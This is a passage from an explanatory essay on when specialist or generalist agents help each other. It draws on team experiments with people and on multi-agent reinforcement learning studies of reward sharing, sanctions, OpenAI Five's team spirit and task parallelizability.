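In *Harmful Help*, Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2008) counted such takeovers. They had 272 management students use a version of the airspace simulation in 68 teams of four. Each student guarded one quadrant of the map but could also disable enemy aircraft in teammates' quadrants, which made them all generalists. Every team faced 144 radar tracks in half an hour. In some teams, each member had 36. In the others, one member had 72 and the other three had 24 each.

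Barnes and colleagues measured help by counting the enemy tracks that teammates cleared from one designated member's quadrant, which in the uneven teams was the overloaded one. The mean and correlation they report work out to about 21 tracks per team when loads were uneven and about 2 when they were even. Members of even teams may also have helped others, but even if all four received as much help as the designated member, the total would be at most about 8. The students had the same abilities in both conditions, so ability alone did not produce much help, but it let them respond when a teammate was overloaded.

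Barnes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Porter, Hollenbeck and others (2003) that found much the same about need. People backed up a teammate more when the teammate had a heavy workload relative to the resources for handling it, and teams with an overloaded member performed better when they gave more backing up. Porter, Gogus and Yu (2010) later studied 69 teams, about half of which had a badly distributed workload. Backing up improved performance only in teams with that problem, and the problem alone was not enough for backing up to help.

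Help also took time from the helper's own work. Barnes and colleagues found that even teams that backed each other up more also missed more enemy tracks in the helpers' own quadrants. They found no significant relation in the uneven teams. They conclude that backing up increases neglect in general, but across all the teams, those that helped more neglected less (a correlation of −0.27). This is probably because the three helpers had only 72 tracks of their own to neglect in uneven teams, compared with 108 in even ones. The evidence that helping increases neglect therefore comes from the even teams, where there was little help to measure.

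This drawback is a fairly small problem for the ability view. A helper with spare time loses little by helping, and a sensible generalist would not help a partner when both are equally busy. But anyone who holds the view has to give up the idea that more help is always better.

### Slacking and waiting

The same teams then played a second half-hour session with new workloads. Members who had received more backing up in the first session disabled fewer enemy tracks in the second, after adjustment for their earlier work and their new load. This result is harder to reconcile with mutual help. Barnes and colleagues found it mainly where another member could see the recipient's tracks without going to look, and so could support a request for help.

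They explain the decline partly by *social loafing*, people's tendency to make less effort in a group than they would alone. They cite a 1993 meta-analysis by Karau and Williams, which found that people loaf more when they think their contribution is not unique. This is always a risk among generalists, since somebody else could do their work. But their own analysis of the decline did not adjust for the workload in the first session. Members who received a lot of help had mostly been swamped, and some may have slackened because they were tired or discouraged rather than because they had learned to rely on help.

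Potential helpers can also leave the job to each other, like the drivers in the snowdrift game. Game theorists call the version for larger groups a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that n generalists could each free a blocked pot, that whoever does so loses 2 points, and that everyone gains 10 once it is free. If all of them hold back with the same probability q, a cook is indifferent between helping and waiting when

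q^(n − 1) = 2/10

With two cooks, each cook's chance of not helping, q, is 0.2, and the chance that nobody helps is 0.2², or 4%. With four, q rises to about 0.58 and the chance that nobody helps rises to about 12%, so adding cooks who can help has made help less likely.

A rule such as "whoever is nearest goes" would solve this, and people or agents that work together for a long time may well settle on one. Teams of two also avoid part of the problem, because a cook in trouble has only one possible helper. But given the calculation, the ability view is better supported for pairs than for large teams.

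### Counting help as part of the job

People who can do a colleague's work may still not see it as part of their job. In *Role Definitions and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, Morrison (1994) surveyed 317 clerical workers about "organizational citizenship behavior", meaning helpful conduct that supports an organisation, often beyond an employee's formal duties. The workers disagreed about which of these acts were part of their jobs, and they were more likely to perform the ones they considered part of their own. Chun-Hsiao Wang's doctoral dissertation on the same behaviour cites a later meta-analysis with the same result.

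This is weaker support for broad roles than it first appears, because Morrison's workers differed in what they considered their duty, which is not the same as how many jobs they could do. A clerk who knows only one job may still feel obliged to help everyone. McAllister, Kamdar and colleagues (2007) even use "role breadth" to mean what employees think their job includes, and treat it separately from how free employees feel to choose whether to do it.

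Training in several jobs might widen a person's sense of duty. But Morrison found that how broadly workers defined their jobs was related to their commitment and to social cues, which suggests that other things matter too. The survey also can't show whether the broad definition or the helping came first, since people who often help may come to regard it as part of the job.

### From people to trained agents

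Some of the drawbacks of mutual help found in people should disappear in trained agents. An artificial cook does not get tired, resent an ungrateful partner or lose self-esteem when helped. But it can still do only one thing at a time, so each step it uses to carry a partner's soup delays its own work.

Slacking could still arise during training. Under a shared reward, a cook whose partner always covers for it receives the points anyway, so it has less incentive to improve. Once training ends and its policy is fixed, though, it can't gradually learn to rely on a helpful partner as a student might.

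The benefits are less certain to carry over to trained agents. A student who sees a teammate's quadrant filling up understands the problem even if it is new, but a reinforcement learner must have met struggling partners during training and earned more reward by helping them. Two cooks that learn together may become so reliable that neither gets stuck often enough for the other to learn how to help. Each would then be able to serve a dish but would not do so when its partner needed it to. Tests in which a trained agent's partner fails are therefore better evidence of whether the benefits carry over than any study of students.

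Experience of a partner's job may not help an agent recognise when that partner is in trouble either. People can imagine themselves in a colleague's place, but a network trained to control both cooks may treat their situations as unrelated if each observation is labelled with the cook that made it. What the network learned as a stuck server may then not affect how it acts as an onion cook watching a stuck server.

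*Does backing up behavior explain the efficacy-performance relationship in teams?* reports that, among 104 four-person teams, those with more confidence in their collective ability performed better, largely because they backed each other up more. An ordinary learned policy has no obvious counterpart to this confidence, though an agent may estimate how much reward an action will bring.

The students in the experiment by Barnes and colleagues also had a financial reason to help each other. Each team received a single score and could win a $40 prize for it, so students who helped a teammate improved their own chance of winning. That incentive may explain their willingness to help as much as their ability does.

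## The case that rewards decide who helps, whatever the roles

On the reward view, an agent's rewards determine whether it gives the help its roles allow. By this reasoning, without something like the team prize, the students would have done little to help an overloaded teammate, even though they were able to clear enemy tracks.

The view that rewards decide who helps leads to two predictions, even though it can sound like a truism when applied to reinforcement learners. If a designer changes how a team divides its rewards but not the agents' abilities, the amount of help should change. Specialists and generalists should also be equally helpful wherever helping earns them the same reward.

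### When stepping in pays

A small payoff model makes the claim more precise. Its numbers are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose that a server gets stuck and its partner could step in. The attempt succeeds with probability p and costs the helper c points' worth of its own work. If it succeeds, the partner gains b. Some of the helper's own reward may also hang on the partner's work, and d is the amount that a successful attempt saves. Finally, w is the weight that the helper puts on the partner's gain. It is 0 if only the helper's own points count and 1 if the partner's points count just as much. Stepping in pays when

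p(d + wb) > c

The dependence view is mostly about d, and the ability view is mostly about p. The reward view focuses on w, which a designer can change without changing anyone's role.

Let b be 10 for everyone. The specialist is an onion cook that has hardly ever served, so p is only 0.2. It will lose 8 points of its own if the soup stays in the pot, which makes d = 8, and stepping in costs it just 1 point because it has little else to do while the pot is full. The generalist is good at serving, with p = 0.9. But it makes its own soups, so d = 0, and it has to abandon one of them to help, so c = 3. Their net gains from stepping in are

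specialist: 0.2(8 + 10w) − 1 = 0.6 + 2w

generalist: 0.9(0 + 10w) − 3 = 9w − 3

The specialist gains by trying even when w is 0, although it will probably fail, while the generalist gains only when w is above one third. When w is above about 0.51, the generalist's help is worth more than the specialist's because it usually works.

Supplying gives a different result. Handing over an onion nearly always succeeds, so let p = 1 for both agents, and let c = 1. The specialist's partner still needs the onion badly (b = 10), and 8 points of the specialist's own reward still depend on it (d = 8), so the specialist's net gain is 7 + 10w. The generalist's partner can fetch its own onions and saves only a few steps, so b = 1 and d = 0. The generalist's net gain is w − 1, which is never above zero, so it supplies nothing.

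| Weight on partner's gain (w) | Specialist steps in | Generalist steps in | Specialist supplies | Generalist supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | −3 | 7 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | −0.75 | 9.5 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 12 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 6 | 17 | 0 |

In this kitchen, specialists supply each other at every value of w, while generalists never do. Whether a specialist or a generalist is the better partner in an emergency depends on w.

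### Which assumptions drive the result

The specialist steps in at w = 0 largely because it loses little by doing so. If it lost 3 points, as the generalist does, it would need a w above 0.7 to step in, and the generalist would be the readier helper. Assuming a small loss is reasonable when the specialist's own work has stalled behind its partner's, but much less so when it can go on filling other pots.

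The specialist's chance of success, p, also matters. For a specialist in the strict sense that Mieczkowski and colleagues use, p is zero, so no reward can make stepping in worthwhile. For a less strict specialist, a fall in p from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the w needed to make stepping in worthwhile from 0 to 0.2.

The value of d depends on the reward scheme as well as the roles. An onion cook loses 8 points when a soup goes unserved only if the rules reward it for served soups. If they rewarded it for each onion in the pot, the same cook with the same narrow role would have d = 0 and would step in only if w were above 0.5. This is perhaps the best argument for the reward view, because it means the designer partly creates the dependence between specialists by choosing when to reward them.

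Roles still matter in the model, however, because breadth changes p and often c, d and how much the partner needs. With w fixed at 0.25, the specialist in the example helps but the generalist does not. A defender of the reward view therefore has to say that roles matter only through their effect on the balance of costs and rewards, which is a weaker claim than saying they are irrelevant, but one that experiments can test.

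### Two diets

Testing this view requires agents with separate rewards, because a fully shared reward sets w at 1 for every agent. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019) designed a game called Allelopathy, in which separately rewarded agents eat two types of shrub, each of which suppresses the growth of the other nearby. Agents gain from specialising, because they earn more per shrub the longer they stick to one type and drop back to 1 point when they switch. Agents that specialise in different types also help each other, because eating one type clears space for the other.

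In one version of the game, the two diets earn very different rewards. Type A shrubs are more common but are never worth more than 8 points each, while type B shrubs can be worth up to 250. If the reward rises by 1 point with each consecutive shrub, as these limits suggest, 100 type A shrubs in a row are worth 772 points and 100 type B shrubs are worth 5,050.

Leibo and colleagues ran many copies of the game, which they called islands, and divided 960 agents into "species", each controlled by one neural network. When a species earned more on an island, more of its members played there in later games. This rule is the "Malthusian" part of the method, after Thomas Malthus's argument that populations grow when incomes rise. In both versions of the game, agents earned more in runs with four species than in runs with one, both in total and individually. Leibo and colleagues explain that a single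 network has to store both diets and work out which to follow, whereas separate species can gradually adopt different diets and make each other's specialism more profitable.

The agents supply each other only as a by-product of eating. In the payoff model, an agent gives up nothing by helping this way, because it earns points from the same act that benefits its neighbours, so it doesn't need to put any weight on other agents' rewards.

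Both kinds of specialist do better when the other is around, but someone has to eat type A, and each agent would rather eat type B. Leibo and colleagues therefore call the uneven version a social dilemma. They compared the performance of whole islands rather than individual agents, and a high average can hide a minority that earns little reward. Some necessary jobs, unlike eating type A, earn no reward.

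### Cleaning the river

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) uses the game Cleanup as an example of a public goods dilemma, in which an individual makes a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect from a field. The apples grow only if a nearby river is clean enough, and pollution keeps building up. Cleaning the river earns no points and takes time away from picking apples. Some agents must therefore clean so that others can harvest. Researchers have since trained small language models on the game too.

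A cleaner supplies its partners with apples. If it returns to the field in time, it also gets some of them, so it has a small stake in its own work. A full-time cleaner never returns, so its d is zero. It has a reason to clean only if it puts some weight on other agents' rewards or somebody rewards it for cleaning.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much weight is enough. Their version has seven agents, and no apples grow once pollution reaches 40%. Each agent keeps a proportion s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that with n agents its final reward is

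s × (own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

Dividing the weight on one partner's reward by the weight on the agent's own gives the w of the payoff model:

w = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s)

An agent that keeps everything has w = 0. With seven agents, w reaches 1 when each keeps one seventh.

Willis and colleagues began with a policy that had learned to clean and harvest while playing alone, and added players one at a time until there were seven. Each agent had its own network and could develop its own habits. They then gradually increased how much of their rewards the agents shared. When the agents kept a third of their rewards (w = 1/3), they averaged 3,646 points between them. When they kept a quarter (w = 0.5), they averaged 4,613, and further sharing brought no improvement. Willis and colleagues put the threshold at the point where an agent keeps between 0.25 and 0.29 of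 its own reward, or a w of roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

In a recording made before the sharing began, three agents clean the river at the start and then leave to pick apples. They return only when pollution has built up so much that apples stop appearing. In one made after the sharing began, one of the three has become a full-time cleaner, and its only reward is its share of what the others pick.

This is the clearest evidence for the reward view because every agent had already learned both jobs. After the rewards changed, one agent narrowed its role in a way that benefited the others. Designers who later compared that team with a less specialised one might conclude that specialising had made the agents more helpful, when sharing the rewards had produced both the specialist and the help.

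The agents had also trained for longer by the time they shared the most, which could explain part of the improvement. To account for this, Willis and colleagues trained new groups of seven directly from the solo policy, each with a fixed level of sharing. Groups that shared nothing never settled into cooperation. Groups at the threshold did, as did groups slightly below it, though more slowly. Agents that have already learned selfish habits therefore seem to need more sharing to cooperate than agents that haven't.

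The groups at the threshold did better than those with a full team reward, where agents share everything equally. This may be because an agent that keeps more of its own reward can tell more easily which of its actions produced it. Willis and colleagues also warn that a team reward can produce "lazy" agents.

Besides sharing rewards, there are other ways to make agents care about each other's results. In the 2018 work on inequity aversion, agents received a penalty for unequal rewards. Agents that disliked earning more than others cooperated more in Cleanup, but a dislike of earning less did not have this effect. That makes sense if the harvesters are the ones who need a reason to change. A penalty for earning less falls hardest on whichever agent is cleaning, which gives it another reason to stop.

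### Paying the cleaners

Human societies usually pay somebody to clear their drains rather than asking everyone to pool their income. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) simulated a version of this arrangement in a game called settlement maintenance, which shares some features with Cleanup.

Each agent occupies a cell of a 10-by-10 grid and interacts with its eight neighbours. At every step it chooses one of four roles:

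- Foragers collect a modest amount of food on their own.
- Hunters get more, up to 6 points each, but only if enough of their neighbours hunt too.
- Cleaners earn nothing, but stop waste from building up around them and reducing everyone's food.
- Soldiers earn nothing either, but protect their neighbours from attacks that would take all their food.

The agents learn by keeping a running estimate of the reward from each role and usually choosing the one with the highest estimate. When each agent was rewarded only for its own food, they all became foragers. None cleaned or defended the settlement, and none learned to hunt, because at least five agents would have had to try it at once.

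Yaman and colleagues then added sanctions, which are rules about how an agent in one role treats neighbours in another. An agent can "encourage" a neighbour by giving it food from its own supply, or "discourage" it by taking some of the neighbour's food away. A group's rules start out random. A computer program makes small changes to them, lets the agents relearn their roles under the new rules, and keeps the changes if the group's average payoff improves. Each rule also carries a small penalty, which favours simple systems.

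In a settlement with moderate waste and frequent attacks, one such process produced three rules. Hunters took 2.28 points from each neighbouring forager, gave 0.57 to each neighbouring cleaner and gave 0.42 to each neighbouring soldier. The first rule pushed foragers to become hunters, and the other two rewarded cleaning and soldiering. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters could collect about 4.6 points per step for a job that otherwise earned none.

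With sanctions, the groups came close to the best arrangement of roles that Yaman and colleagues could find by direct search. The cleaners and soldiers spread out so that the areas they served overlapped as little as possible. Agents could change roles at any step, but they settled into stable ones. As on the river, agents that could do every job became specialists because of how the group distributed its rewards.

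Yaman and colleagues also tried agents that gave half the weight to their neighbours' average payoff, and others that gave it all the weight. Both did better than selfish agents but worse than agents with sanctions. A general concern for others may be hard to learn from, because the neighbours' average changes for many reasons, while a payment for cleaning arrives whenever an agent cleans. If so, how directly a reward is tied to helping can matter as much as the size of w.

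Good rules were sometimes hard to find. In the same paper's second game, herders share a pasture that they can graze greedily or considerately, and workers help the grass grow. With the penalty on extra rules, only 4 of 30 runs in one version and 7 of 30 in another produced rules that kept the pasture alive.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the agents cannot refuse to apply the rules. A selfish hunter would prefer to let the other hunters reward the cleaner, which recreates the original problem. Yaman and colleagues assume that groups have another norm that makes members enforce the rules, and cite laboratory and field studies of people in support.

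Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) partly removed this assumption in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents saw every sanction, and each learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. Norms emerged in groups of these agents. But the designers still supplied a reason to enforce the norms by building in a motivation to punish in accord with the group.

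Paid cleaning, like the farmers' barter, is closer to trade than to helping a stuck partner. These experiments don't show that a cleaner would take over for a hunter in trouble.

### Team spirit

OpenAI Five, the program that defeated the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, is an early and very large example of setting w. Two teams of five play the game, and each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities. OpenAI (2018) explained that the program's heroes had no communication channel and that their teamwork depended on a setting called "team spirit", which determined the weight each hero gave to the team's average reward relative to its own.

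*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula. If a hero's own reward is ρᵢ, the team's average is ρ̄ and team spirit is τ, the hero's final reward is

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

A hero's own reward makes up a fifth of the average, so it receives a total weight of 1 − τ + τ/5. Each teammate's reward receives τ/5. The w of the payoff model is the second of these divided by the first, or

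w = τ / (5 − 4τ)

In a team of five, w grows slowly at first as team spirit rises. A team spirit of 0.3 gives a w of only about 0.08, and 0.8 gives about 0.44. The generalist in the illustrative kitchen needed a w of one third, which would require a team spirit of about 0.71.

A hero who died lost 1 point. Suppose a hero has an 80% chance of saving a teammate who would otherwise die, but a 30% risk of being killed in the attempt. Ignoring everything else in the game, attempting the rescue increases the hero's expected reward if 0.8w is more than 0.3. This requires a w above 0.375, and therefore a team spirit above 0.75.

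OpenAI wanted the heroes to play for the whole team in the end, but started training with team spirit below 1. Early on, heroes were still learning to fight and collect gold, and a reward that depended on four other beginners would have been a poor measure of their own actions. In a second full training run, OpenAI started team spirit at 0.3 and raised it to 0.8 after about two weeks. OpenAI had planned to raise it to 1, but the new program matched the original's skill before then.

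A smaller experiment compared different values of team spirit early in training. At the lowest skill levels, heroes with no team spirit improved fastest, but a value of 0.5 soon became better. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that 1 would be best later on, but the comparison was too short to test this. OpenAI also tried choosing one of four values at random for each game and telling the heroes which applied, but soon abandoned this because it did not seem to help.

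These results measure how well the team played, and OpenAI did not count rescues or other kinds of help. A professional commentator who played against an early version said the bots felt like "five selfless players", but that is only an impression. Even at a team spirit of zero, every hero on a team received the reward for winning or for destroying an enemy tower, so the experiment compared partly shared rewards with more fully shared ones.

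The evidence does establish that raising w has a drawback the payoff model leaves out. In the model, the helper already knows what its actions achieve. A learner has to find this out from its rewards, which is harder the more those rewards depend on other agents. Willis and colleagues suspected the same problem when full sharing did worse than partial sharing. A sensible designer might therefore reward agents mainly for their own work until they are competent, then raise w.

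One number may also not be enough to describe an agent's incentives in a large group. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) gives each agent separate weights for its own reward, its team's reward and the reward of the whole system of teams. A cook that puts all its weight on its own kitchen's reward would have reason to serve for a colleague but not to lend a pan to the kitchen next door, so whether it counts as helpful depends on which team needs the help.

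### Cooperation without a shared reward

Agents that put no weight on each other's rewards can still gain by returning favours, as the two generalists did. But they need to expect that their help will be repaid, and independent learners often fail to develop that expectation.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) produced cooperation by changing whom the agents trained with. The agents played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player gets a higher reward in any single round by defecting, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and each agent learned only from its own reward.

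The agents played half their games against another learner. In the other half they faced simple opponents, each with a fixed probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew these probabilities at random, so the opponents varied a great deal. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they were facing.

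Agents trained on this mixture came to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed opponents, the agents ended up defecting. The agents also defected when the fixed opponents remained but they received information about their opponent at the start of each game.

Further experiments suggest why. An agent that meets many kinds of opponent learns to adapt during a game, finding the highest-scoring reply to whatever the other player is doing, and this lets other agents exploit it. Weis and colleagues froze one such agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. But when two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more over time.

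This route to cooperation is less friendly than a favour between partners, but it still fits the reward view. The agents cooperated when their partners' reactions made defection unprofitable, without a designer having to give them a stake in each other's success.

The experiment varied the players' partners but not their roles. Both players always had the same two moves, with no work to divide, so neither was a specialist. In VentureBeat, Alexander Meulemans, a co-author of the paper, advises developers to train with a mixed pool "rather than training a small set of agents with fixed roles". This may be good advice, but the paper did not compare its agents with agents in fixed roles. VentureBeat also describes the method as training a large language model, but the agents in the paper were small networks that played only this game.

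Fixed roles might reduce help, because an agent that always works beside the same specialist knows whom it is dealing with, and in the experiment this knowledge removed cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But specialists usually depend on each other's work in a way these players did not, and the experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

### Incentives that agents miss

The reward view works best if agents find out which actions earn rewards. The apple and banana farmers failed to do this when there was no hunger. Willis and colleagues provide an even clearer case in a game where five agents eat mushrooms.

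A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green ones therefore makes them more common, so its neighbours eat more of them and it receives a share each time. In the long run, even an entirely selfish agent does better by eating green.

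Agents that trained in a group of five from the beginning ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, and all of them earned little reward. Agents that first trained alone, with others joining gradually, learned to eat green ones. A lone agent gets both points from a green mushroom, so the benefit is obvious at first, and the habit can survive as the group grows.

Both groups ended up playing the same game with the same separate rewards, yet one was much more generous than the other. Making the agents share their rewards didn't help, and it slightly lowered the total. The obstacle was the delay between eating a green mushroom and benefiting from the ones that others ate later.

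A designer who knows the payoffs still can't predict whether agents will help, even if a defender of the reward view is right that the selfish group was badly trained. The order in which agents learn also matters, and role breadth may have an effect here that the payoff model misses. An agent that learns Clean Up on its own has to master both cleaning and harvesting to get any apples, and it can see that a clean river brings them back. Cleaning is still hard to discover, because a very dirty river needs many steps of work before any apples grow. An agent trained only to harvest would never have seen cleaning bring the apples back, however much the rules later rewarded it for cleaning.

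## Which tasks favour specialists and which favour generalists

A designer choosing agents' roles has to consider the task as well as how the roles affect help. In some tasks, two generalists finish twice as much work as one, while in others the second generalist mostly gets in the way. The task also affects how much agents can help each other, since agents that divide a job have to pass things to each other and agents that each do a whole job may not.

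Two theories predict which kind of team a task favours. Mieczkowski and colleagues base their prediction on whether the environment allows several agents to do the same job at once. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, base theirs on how the reward combines the agents' efforts.

### Room for another cook

Mieczkowski and colleagues adapt Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule about computers. Adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. If they make a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the speed-up for the whole program is

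1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

When two processors split half of a program's work equally, the program runs about 1.33 times as fast, which is 1/(0.5 + 0.25). The other half would take just as long even with a hundred processors.

To apply this to a kitchen, Mieczkowski and colleagues draw the recipe as a *task graph*. Its points are objects, such as an onion, a pot of soup and a filled bowl, and each arrow between them is a subtask that turns one into the next. Every subtask i has two numbers:

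- f(i) is the fraction of the total time that it takes. Mieczkowski and colleagues estimate this from the length of the path between workstations and count cooking as 10 time steps.
- B(i) is its capacity, the number of agents that can do it at once. One pot gives cooking a capacity of 1, and a narrow passage can limit the capacity of any subtask that requires walking through it.

In a team of N agents, the last one to join speeds up subtask i by

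s(i) = min(N, B(i)) / min(N − 1, B(i))

The top line is the number of agents that can work on the subtask with the newcomer, and the bottom line is the number without it. For two cooks, s(i) is 2 if there is room for both and 1 if there isn't. The speed-up for the whole task, which Mieczkowski and colleagues call *task parallelizability*, is

S = 1 / Σ [f(i)/s(i)]

Suppose that a soup takes one cook 40 steps, half of them for handling ingredients and bowls and half for cooking in the pot. With one pot, a second cook doubles the speed of the handling but not of the cooking, so

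S = 1 / (0.5/2 + 0.5/1) = 1.33

One cook needs 80 steps to make two soups, one after the other. Two cooks working side by side can do the handling in 20 steps, but cooking both soups in one pot still takes 40, for a total of 60. A second pot cuts the total to 40 steps, so S is 2.

A third cook adds less than the second, since the team grows only from two to three and S can't exceed 3/2 even with a pot for everyone. With only two pots, S is 1/(0.5/1.5 + 0.5/1), or 1.2. A kitchen that is ideal for two generalists can therefore be rather poor for three.

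The theory predicts that agents will specialise more when S is low. But S measures only what generalists gain from another generalist, and the formula doesn't estimate how much soup a pair of specialists would make. It also assumes that each subtask starts only after the previous one finishes. In practice, cooks can fetch the next onions while a soup cooks, so S may overstate or understate the value of a second cook.

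### Pots, passages and tomatoes

In the first version of their paper, Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the prediction in 3,200 simulated kitchens. They combined 14 floor plans, five recipes and different numbers of workstations, and placed the workstations at random. In each kitchen they trained two independent agents five times and kept the pair that earned the most reward.

Most teams of two divided the work either almost completely or hardly at all. The specialisation index was above 0.9 for 48.9% of teams and below 0.1 for 22.3%. Teams that scored at least 0.5 counted as specialists, and they made up 74.9% of the total.

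As the theory predicts, the average index was higher with one pot (0.77) than with two (0.57). The total number of workstations made no significant difference, probably because a cook uses an onion pile for only a moment, while a soup occupies a pot for much longer. The index also varied with the number of narrow passages, averaging 0.61 in the kitchens with the fewest and 0.86 in those with the most.

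Mieczkowski and colleagues also report that agents specialise more when a recipe has more ingredients, but this result is less clear. The average index rose from 0.54 for one ingredient to 0.73 for two, then fell to 0.67 for three. The kind of ingredient seems to matter more than the number. Onion-only soups averaged between 0.56 and 0.65, with no steady rise from one onion to three, while the two recipes with a tomato averaged 0.77 and 0.82. The index counts handling onions and handling tomatoes as different actions, so two cooks who each handle one ingredient look specialised even if they do the rest of the work the same way.

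Overall, the correlation between S and the index was −0.486, where −1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly. A statistical model that used S to classify teams as specialist or generalist was right 74.2% of the time, about as often as if it had called every team specialist (about 75%).

The model was right 93% of the time when it predicted specialists, but only 46% of the time when it predicted generalists. Agents often specialised even in kitchens with room for both to do everything. This is partly because they specialised more in larger kitchens, where good strategies are harder to learn.

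### Smaller kitchens, clearer results

In their next experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues made every kitchen five tiles by five. They combined six floor plans, one or two pots, four workstation arrangements and three onion soups, for a total of 144 combinations. They trained ten pairs for each combination and again kept the best pair.

After four exclusions, 81 specialist teams and 59 generalist teams remained. The correlation with S strengthened to −0.667, and the sorting model got 90.9% of the held-out test cases right. The detailed scores exactly match one mistake in 11 test cases, so this percentage may be based on very few kitchens. The correlation is better evidence that the theory works when size is held constant.

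The number of pots again had a large effect. Teams averaged an index of 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two, and they also earned more with two. Most floor plans made little difference. Five of the six, including the open room, averaged between 0.30 and 0.40, while the plan with a long divider averaged 0.75. Most of the dividers evidently did not force the cooks to wait for each other.

These experiments show which strategy the most successful pairs learned. Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their strategy, so the results do not directly compare how much soup specialists and generalists would make in the same kitchen. The most successful pairs may specialise when S is low because specialists make more soup in those kitchens, or because that strategy is easier to find.

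The revised paper reorganises the kitchen experiments and adds two standard tests from opposite ends of the scale. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a combat game, any number of agents can fight at once. In the Multi-Particle Environment, where simple agents move around a flat space, bottlenecks have room for only one agent. The paper reports that specialisation closely matched the prediction in both tests. These results extend the theory beyond cooking, but the two tests differ in many other ways, so they can't show that capacity alone causes the difference in specialisation.

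### When the reward favours different behaviour

Suppose two robots have to inspect two bridges, and each bridge has plenty of room for both. S would be high, but one good inspection per bridge may be enough, in which case sending both robots to the same bridge would waste one. The best plan then depends on what the designer rewards.

Amir and colleagues give each agent one unit of effort to divide among several tasks. Effort can mean time or resources, or simply how close an agent gets to a goal. A rule T combines the agents' efforts within each task into a score, and another rule U combines the task scores into the team's reward:

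R = U(T₁, T₂, …)

They then compare the best reward when agents may divide their effort differently, R_het, with the best when all must divide it in the same way, R_hom. The difference is the *heterogeneity gain*:

ΔR = R_het − R_hom

For the two bridges, let T be the maximum, so that each bridge's score is the better of its inspections, and let U be the minimum, so that the team's reward is the lower of the two bridge scores. If each robot takes one bridge, both bridges score 1 and the reward is 1. If the robots must behave identically, their best plan is to spend half their effort on each bridge. Both bridges then score 0.5 and the reward is 0.5, so the heterogeneity gain is 0.5.

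If the designer adds up the efforts within each bridge and then adds the two scores, the gain disappears, because the total is 2 however the robots divide their work, as long as they use all their effort.

In some tasks, agents cannot split their effort. If each robot can visit only one bridge, identical robots go to the same bridge and leave the other uninspected. The minimum is then 0, so the gain rises from 0.5 to 1. Amir and colleagues' formulas give the following gains for two agents and two tasks.

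| Rule within each task | Rule across tasks | Gain if agents can split effort | Gain if each agent must pick one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Minimum | 0.5 | 1 |
| Maximum | Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | Maximum | 0 | 0 |
| Average | Minimum | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | Average or maximum | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | Any of the three | 0 | 0 |

When a task's score is the smallest contribution any agent makes, all agents have to contribute equally for their effort to count, as when several robots lift a heavy object, so behaving differently can't help. If a task's score is instead the largest contribution, and the team's score is its highest task score, one agent doing one task is enough, and the rest of the team might as well do the same task.

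### Why curvature decides

These results follow from a more general principle. A rule for combining efforts within a task can favour unequal efforts, equal efforts or neither. Squaring each agent's effort before adding favours inequality, because efforts of 1 and 0 give 1² + 0² = 1, while two efforts of 0.5 give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Taking square roots instead favours equality, because the unequal pair gives 1 and the equal pair gives about 1.41. Rules that favour inequality are called *Schur-convex*, and rules that favour equality are called *Schur-concave*. A plain sum is both, because it ignores how the efforts are divided.

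Amir and colleagues prove that there is no heterogeneity gain if the rule that combines agents' efforts into a score is Schur-concave for every task. Replacing each agent's effort on a task with the team's average for that task keeps the total effort the same and never lowers the score. A team of identical agents can therefore always do at least as well as a team whose agents differ.

The proof for rules that favour inequality works in the other direction. It starts with the best plan for identical agents and concentrates the effort on each task in as few agents as possible, keeping the total for each task the same. Two agents who each gave 0.5 to both tasks would instead each work full-time on a different task. Under the squaring rule, both task scores rise from 0.5 to 1. The gain is positive if the team's reward always rises with each task score and the rule within each task strictly favours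 inequality, unless the best identical plans all put every agent's entire effort into one task.

That exception is why the rule across tasks matters. Favouring even scores encourages the team to cover all its tasks, whereas favouring one outstanding score encourages every agent to work on the same task, which identical agents can easily do. The case for agents behaving differently from one another is therefore strongest when one rule favours concentration within each task and another favours balance across tasks.

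Whether a task favours specialists can depend on the details of its rules. In the team version of Colonel Blotto, several colonels distribute troops across battlefields against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. Only the total number of troops on each battlefield matters, so the colonels gain nothing by behaving differently from one another. If troops under different colonels fought badly together, the team would do better if the colonels concentrated on different battlefields.

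In level-based foraging, agents have to stand on food to collect it. Suppose there are four agents and three items, and each item needs one agent. Identical agents all go to the same item and collect one per step, while agents that spread out can collect three. If each item needs two agents, the four can form two pairs and collect two items at once.

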